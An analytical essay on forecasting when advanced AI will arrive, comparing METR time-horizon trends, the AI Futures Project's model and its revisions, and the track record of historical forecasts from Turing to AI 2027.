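The practical effect of a given horizon is harder to predict. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's estimates from early 2026, guessed that models would need horizons of about six months to double the speed of research inside AI companies. METR has since judged that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, while the best public models have horizons of about a week. Anthropic's internal models are better, and AI may not explain the whole speed-up. Even so, the guess looks several doublings too high, though the trend in the horizon itself hardly changed.

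Critics also doubt the measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If this made every human time twice as long as it should be, all the horizons would halve and the forecast date would move later by one doubling time. Witkin's more damaging complaint is that software scores the tasks automatically, models never have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. The horizon might grow at a different rate on messier work, and multiplying by a constant would not correct for that.

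### The trend depends on where it starts and how it bends

METR's seven-month doubling time came from models going back to 2019. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three for those released in 2025 alone. The same 16-hour time horizon would take 49, 28 or 21 months to grow to a working year, depending on which models the forecaster includes.

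The post's author expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, and couldn't keep doing so once it took up a large part of their computing budgets. That slowdown hasn't shown up yet. In METR's update of November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about one working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 2,000 would take about 20 months, which gives a date of mid-2028, close to the one from the spring figures.

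To choose between curves less arbitrarily, Epoch AI fitted several to the same history and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Across the three measures that showed an acceleration, two separate straight lines predicted best. This is a good way to find a past change in slope, but it can't predict the next one.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, thinks that the trend must eventually bend upwards. If AI systems one day outperform people at tasks of every length, their horizon will have no limit, and steady doubling never gets there. Suppose instead that the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take

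4 × (1 − 0.9⁷)/0.1 ≈ 21 months

and infinitely many take only 4/0.1 = 40. If each doubling takes 10% *more* time, seven of them take 38 months. A few years of noisy data can't easily distinguish these cases, but the working year arrives in early 2028 in one and in mid-2029 in the other.

The data are noisiest for the most capable models, where they matter most. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few tasks that it failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The range from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

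Kinniment and colleagues tried to fix this in the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added much longer tasks, though METR estimated how long these would take a person. An error in those estimates would directly affect the time horizons calculated for the newest models.

A straight line on a chart of an index such as the ECI shows steady progress only if each point on the index stands for the same amount of ability, as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability works like this. Hours are at least real units, but nobody knows whether going from one hour to two is as big an improvement as going from one year to two. The steady doubling is a pattern in past results, and forecasters have no theory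 that implies it must continue.

### The AI Futures Model

Simple extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project built a model to include it, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how it works. It calculates when AI will reach a series of milestones:

- **Automated coder:** a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
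- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** roughly the point at which a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its automated ones.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model tracks "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding, so researchers can set up experiments faster. Their experiments improve the methods, which raises effective compute again. This loop can only run so fast, because good ideas become harder to find and experiments need chips.

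Because chips are scarce, the model also includes "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. If AI picks experiments that yield twice as much information, research speeds up with the same chips. After coding is automated, most of the further acceleration in the model comes from better research taste.

The first version used METR's horizon to date the automated coder. By August 2026 its builders had become unhappy with that, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They prefer uplift and offer a simple version of the calculation. An uplift of 1 means no gain at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

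months = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

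He could defend quite different inputs. A METR experiment found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
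| 1.2 | May 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is just as uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months in deference to colleagues who thought the true figure was higher.

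METR's survey of technical workers gives a slower trend. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, which implies that the added value doubled about every seven months. They expected only 2.5 times by March 2027, a rate at which the added value would take about 20 months to double. The value of work isn't the same as coding speed, but respondents apparently expected growth to slow. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate what AI does for them.

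To calculate a date from revenue, the forecasters assume that the leading company's revenue will keep growing tenfold for every 15 points gained on the ECI, and then guess how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. They also guess that Anthropic's revenue growth, which had been about tenfold a year, will slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

Past growth in horizons, revenue and computing power can be measured, but forecasters have to judge much of the rest themselves. Each chooses how much weight to give the three methods, what level counts as an automated coder, and how fast AI's research taste improves. For that last rate, Lifland uses 2.3 on the model's scale, Halstead 2.69 and Kokotajlo 3. Such choices lead to very different dates. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance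 that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance for arrival by October 2070.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, but their agreement is less reassuring because he chose the inputs to all of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he settled on his values.

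### What METR's study did to the forecast

METR's study of Anthropic prompted a much bigger change. Five days after it was published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

Two simple calculations from METR's estimates put the speed-up from AI at about 1.7. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. Without AI, the pace would then be 1.2 times the old one, and 2/1.2 is 1.67. Using the 80% as an exponent instead gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The choice of calculation matters far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. By the first calculation, the speed-up is 1.3 if AI caused only half of the increase, and between 1.2 and 2.1 if the 80% is right but the overall pace is anywhere in METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

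In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate seriously and calculated new dates for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
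| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point raises research speed by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
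| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because most of the methods use METR's study or Anthropic's reports about itself. If Anthropic is unusual, or its index exaggerates recent gains, several of the dates will move later.

To get the February date, the forecasters run the model many times with different inputs and keep only the runs in which AI's speed-up reaches 1.7 by November 2026. This is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model includes the true explanation for the speed-up. But if Anthropic sped up for a reason that the model omits, the remaining runs reached the right number for the wrong reason, and there is little basis for trusting what they show for 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their mistake but couldn't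 reach a firm conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The evidence for that is mixed. Halstead mentioned early results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. But according to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is closer to designing an evaluation than to solving a problem with a known answer, so METR's result is a reason to doubt the earliest dates.

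All the forecasters on the team now think that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The forecasters assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, which is far from certain. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. For example, if a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

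Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". Without any slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This disagreement is milder than it sounds, since forecasters at 55% and 40% should prepare for much the same year. He objects more to how suddenly people changed their minds. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing this acceleration for months, and he asks why anyone's forecast should depend so heavily on the exact points on one company's graph. He also warns that small differences in acceleration can move the dates a lot, as the bending curves above show.

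Others doubt that AI caused the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were sceptical of the study. Sceptics pointed out that METR's public evidence was thin and that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown faster than its models' abilities. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend on chips for experiments and for running their agents. If that spending is the main cause, Anthropic can sustain the pace only while its budget grows, and it is a mistake to keep the runs with a strong feedback loop.

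### Much shorter horizons on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the starting point of most of these calculations. OpenAI and Google have published how often AI succeeds at tasks from their own research, and the tasks it could handle were far shorter than those in METR's results. After allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, Naam calculates that the horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's benchmark from models' ECI scores gives a horizon 41 times longer than Google's and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

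Some of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. A constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months, and Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for such differences. His more serious claim is that the horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than the benchmark suggests.

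OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two groups of tasks, and fitting METR's type of curve to them gives a rough check:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

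The calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the horizon at 80% barely changed. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, so the curve of success against task length became flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks.

The implied 80% horizon is far too sensitive to small changes in the data to extrapolate, because OpenAI's figures here don't cover tasks that short. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 12% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would appear to have shrunk since then. The 50% horizon is less sensitive. If it starts at two and a quarter hours and doubles every five months, it reaches a working year in about 49 months, near the end of 2030. That is more than two years later than METR's latest trend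 implies.

Even that trend may partly reflect which tasks researchers give to agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. If staff gave the agents more monitoring, the average success rate would rise even if the models hadn't improved. Naam is right that forecasters should use this kind of data where it exists. It makes the earliest dates look less likely, but progress still doesn't look slow, since agents' success rate on half-day research tasks more than doubled in seven months.

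### What these dates leave out

A superhuman AI researcher or a top-expert-dominating AI would not need a humanlike body or mind. Reaching either milestone would not be enough to pass Harnad's total Turing test, and neither milestone includes the physical work required for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The step from AI research ability to general ability is also the least developed part of the AI Futures Model. Its builders say they translate one into the other only very roughly, so the 35–65% estimate for top-expert-dominating AI is less reliable than the dates for automated research. They expect automated researchers to build the more general system quickly. That could happen, and such researchers might also help design better robots, but the model leaves out automated work on hardware.

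Using such a system in ordinary workplaces would take more time. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Forecasters have no direct measurements of the models that matter most to the 2027 dates. METR saw index scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but did not test their time horizons. Benjamin Todd has used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but his estimate assumes that the past relationship between index scores and time horizons still holds. Both the index and the time-horizon tests become less precise as models approach full marks, so forecasters have the weakest evidence about the months when they believe progress sped up.

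## How past predictions have turned out

People have been predicting dates for human-like machines since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. The famous early forecasts were mostly too optimistic. More recent forecasts of language models' abilities have mostly been too cautious, so forecasters can't correct for past mistakes just by adding a few decades.

### Turing's two forecasts

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game well. By this he meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

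Turing was right about the hardware. By 2000, home computers had far more storage than the 10⁹ binary digits he predicted, which is 125 megabytes, or about 5,700 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer. But no program of the time is known to have fooled 30% of interrogators in a fair five-minute game. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, ELIZA still fell short at 23%, while Meta's LLaMa reached 38% without a persona, so Turing's prediction took about 75 years to come true instead of fifty.

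Even that assessment is generous to Turing, because his forecast assumed a machine with only 125 megabytes of storage. The LLaMa model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, or 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed. Nobody has shown that a program can do as well within his limit, so the full forecast may still be unmet.

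Turing gave a much later date for a harder test in a BBC discussion broadcast in January 1952. When his colleague Max Newman asked about a machine standing a chance with "no questions barred", Turing said it would take "at least 100 years". In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses this answer to dispute the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. People still disagree about whether the 70% figure was meant as a pass mark, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

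Turing may not have changed his mind between 1950 and 1952, because fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is much easier than answering any question convincingly. If a machine passes the test in Kurzweil's bet by 2029, with each judge questioning it for two hours, Turing's estimate for the harder test will start to look too cautious.

### Simon, Minsky and the early optimists

Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts to read them in context. These are some of the best known:

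| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | 1980 | Missed |
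| Marvin Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime | Minsky died in 2016 | Too vague to score |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", few kinds of intellectual work will be beyond machines | 1990s | Missed |

Simon's chess forecast came true after 40 years instead of ten. Many of his colleagues had thought that anyone who built a machine that mastered chess would have found the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, could only play chess.

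Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

This defence only partly works. Comparative advantage determines which jobs it pays to give to machines, so it can leave work for people even if machines can do everything. But Simon said that machines would be *technologically* capable of any work by 1980, and they weren't. He did not predict that they would do it all more cheaply than people, which HLMI also requires.

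The most extreme quotation from the period is probably unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained errors elsewhere. It called Turing "Ronald" and said a robot could roam the moon for months, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

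Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years to build. This range honestly reflects their uncertainty, but it is so wide that nobody can learn much from whether the forecast comes true.

Some forecasts were more sober, but people quote them less often. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons within a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He was right about those decades, though such networks are now the basis of language models.

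In a survey published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said longer. Most therefore gave dates that had passed by the early 2020s, but almost three quarters expected it later than Simon did. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds these scientists more pessimistic than people who had made public statements. Published forecasts alone therefore make the early field look more confident than it was.

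Muehlhauser found one clear wave of researchers promising human-level machines, which ended around 1973, although many people believe researchers have made such promises again and again. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. The collection of forecasts he examined had only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

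### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

The best-known study of old forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It uses 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit worried about the risks of advanced AI, had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level machines.

Armstrong turned each prediction into a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, so "2030 to 2050" became 2040. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that. He didn't adjust dates for superhuman or slightly subhuman AI, because the collection had similar numbers of both. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

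The most common forecasts in the study put AI 16 to 25 years away. These made up 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). A cynical explanation is that a forecast of about twenty years makes the forecaster's work seem important but is too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

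They concluded that experts predicted this no better than anyone else, because the two groups' forecasts looked almost identical and both resembled the 15 forecasts that had already failed.

The resemblance between recent forecasts and failed ones is weak evidence that the recent ones are wrong. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed by then had failed, while those with later dates, such as a 1970 forecast that it would take a century, hadn't yet been tested. The failure of a twenty-year forecast from 1965 doesn't show that one from 2010 will fail.

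Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (Katja Grace, 2016) points out that the spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each prediction was justified, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

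Armstrong then divided the forecasters by what they did:

| Group | Forecasts of 10–25 years | Forecasts over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, with people who had chosen to work on general AI expecting it soonest. This may be because few people would devote a career to something they expected to take a century. The table doesn't show which group was right.

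Another problem Muehlhauser found was that the forecasts came from a small circle. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the version he examined, 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, 18 from futurists who had known each other since the 1990s, and five from the earliest AI scientists. People close to the Singularity Institute had searched for the forecasts, and they may have collected the ones that were easiest for them to find. By 2018 there were about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, including survey answers, according to a count cited in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

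So the study supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it. The forecasts differed by a century or more, so many of them must be badly wrong. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that a group's combined forecast can still be useful when most of its members are wrong. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, the median date by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not is 2037. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042 for HLMI, so the forecasts that people used to mock for always putting human-level AI twenty years away may turn out to be about right.

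### How to score a forecast

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the same forecaster may have made predictions about nearer events. The usual method is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no event is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

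The score rewards honesty. Suppose that a forecaster really believes the probability is q but reports p. The score they expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero when p equals q. Forecasters therefore expect the best score when they report the probability they believe, and reporting a higher or lower one makes the expected score worse.

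In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks, which included a question about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and specialists in AI and other relevant fields gave 8.6%, according to the institute's later review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard, and the contest's own coordinators marked Google's answers. The scores are:

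| Forecaster | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | (0.023 − 1)² | 0.95 |
| Specialists | (0.086 − 1)² | 0.84 |
| Someone who said 50% | (0.5 − 1)² | 0.25 |

Both groups did badly. The Brier score makes the gap between them look small, although the specialists thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. A logarithmic score, −ln(p), penalises misplaced confidence more heavily. It gives the superforecasters 3.8 and the specialists 2.5. Someone who had said 0.1% would score 6.9, but would do barely worse than the superforecasters under the Brier score.

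One surprise doesn't prove much, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 cases. But the tournament also asked how well models would do by mid-2025 on three benchmarks. The probabilities people gave to scores at least as high as the real ones were:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
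| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These figures would average about 50% for well-calibrated forecasters, because results should exceed their expectations about half the time. Here every figure is below 50%. The questions aren't independent, though, because one unexpected improvement in language models would raise all the scores together. The low figures are therefore better seen as a failure to foresee one big development than as four separate mistakes.

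People who later built these systems also underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, recalled that as a graduate student in 2021 he forecast a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 and thought other people were too optimistic.

Some current forecasts can soon be scored. The experts on the institute's panel expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours in spring 2026. If horizons kept doubling about every four months, models reached eight hours in the second half of 2026. The experts' median forecast would then be several years too late on a near-term question, although an early event doesn't refute a median.

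Forecasters have some skill at predicting AI. Open Philanthropy describes an analysis of 152 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. These forecasts were significantly better than chance, but less accurate than the site's average for all subjects.

### Right on average, wrong about which

AI Impacts' 2016 survey is old enough to check on many individual tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* sets the dates the researchers gave beside what had happened by about 2022. Here are eleven of the tasks:

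| Task | Expected | Met by 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the game Angry Birds | 2020 | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | No |
| Sort lists much longer than any seen in training | 2021 | Yes |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | No |
| Beat the best Atari players without knowledge of the particular game | 2026 | No |
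| Beat the best runners over 5 km | 2026 | No |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | No |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer searchable but open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | Yes |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | Yes |

The expected dates are medians, so a task that arrives early or late doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. To score them, one needs a probability for 2022. A simple assumption is that the chance of a task being met within t years is

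1 − 0.5^(t/m)

where m is the median wait. A task with a median of 2026 has m = 10, which gives it a chance of 1 − 0.5^0.6, or 34%, by 2022. A task expected in 2021 has a 57% chance. Adding up these chances gives the number of tasks that the researchers should have expected to see by 2022:

| Kind of task | Number | Expected by 2022 | Met by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, programming and sorting | 5 | 2.2 | 5 |
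| Games and physical tasks | 6 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 4.9 | 5 |

The researchers predicted the overall pace almost exactly but had little idea which tasks would come first. Their average Brier score on these assumptions is 0.28, slightly worse than if they had given every task a 50% chance. The eleven tasks aren't a random sample, and a different curve would change the numbers a little, but the split between language tasks and the others is so clear that these limitations don't matter much.

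The researchers expected machines to handle laundry years before they could answer open-ended questions well, but the reverse happened. A forecaster in 2016 who got AI's average progress right would still have been too pessimistic about text conversation and too optimistic about robots. A single date for both would have been wrong for each, and forecasts of machines indistinguishable from humans risk the same error.

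### When a date keeps moving

Another way to test a distant forecast is to look at how it changes. Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next year should move it now. If their revisions keep going in the same direction, they have probably been slow to learn.

This test is easy to misuse, because a median should drift later while nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 62% by 2070. If 2030 comes without the event, the forecaster must discard the 10%. The chance by 2050 falls to

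(50 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 44%

and the median moves from 2050 to about 2058, although the forecaster has made no mistake and has learned nothing except that it hasn't happened yet. The probability for a fixed year is a fairer thing to track. In this example it has a 10% chance of rising to 100% and a 90% chance of falling to 44%, which average out to the original 50%.

Medians that keep moving earlier are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than medians that move later at a similar speed. The AI Impacts survey dates for high-level machine intelligence have moved earlier every time, so the researchers as a group seem to have underestimated progress. I. J. Good's central date moved later overall. It was 1979 in his 1959 forecast and 1978 in his 1962 forecast, but by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994, a shift of about 16 years in the eight years since 1962.

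The AI Futures Project's dates have gone in both directions. These are Daniel Kokotajlo's medians, and the milestone changes partway through:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |

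An automated coder would normally come before an intelligence explosion, so the move during 2025 was probably larger than the table shows. In 2026, Eli Lifland's date for an automated coder also moved earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030 in spring and then to January 2030.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in spring. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four, based on data showing that new models had kept up the fast trend. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. By simple extrapolation, that alone brings the date forward by six months, out of a total change of about a year and a half.

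The team's revisions show no consistent bias towards earlier or later dates. They might still be too large. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have shown that if a rational forecaster starts with probability p, the squared changes in that probability should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question is settled. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, this is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 30%, then 60%, 40% and 70% has already used up

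0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.26

and still doesn't know the answer. One forecaster can exceed the limit by bad luck, but people who regularly do so are overreacting to news. To apply this to the AI Futures team, one would need their probabilities for a fixed year at each date, with the same milestone throughout.

Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" became later between 2025 and July 2026, while the AI Futures team's dates became earlier. Some of this is the ordinary drift of a median forecast as time passes without the event. The date could also move later because no one has organised the right test, even if a capable enough machine already exists. The question requires one system to pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner silver prize, do well on a school exam and a reasoning test, and learn an old video game from limited play, but nobody has awarded a Loebner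 Prize since 2019.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo had a good record before he wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he published a year-by-year scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. Two of the errors it lists were events that happened sooner than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that hadn't appeared by early 2025.

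The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge. People also remember the 2021 scenario because it did well, and have forgotten less accurate ones. But OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote it, when most of its predictions were still untested, so hindsight can't be the only reason people took it seriously.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. They pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Kokotajlo's own median had already moved to 2028 by publication, but the team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year. A forecaster's median can be later than the most likely year if they think the event might take much longer. Alexander suggested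 reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which implies that he expected slower progress.

So far it has been. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project put the real pace at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario. At a constant 65%, an event that the scenario places 27 months after publication would take

27/0.65 = 41.5 months

which moves human-level AI from mid-2027 to autumn 2028, and superintelligence from early 2028 to about summer 2029. At that pace, events take about one and a half times as long as the scenario allowed. This is a much smaller error than Simon's, who allowed twenty years for his 1960 forecast, which still hasn't come true after more than sixty.

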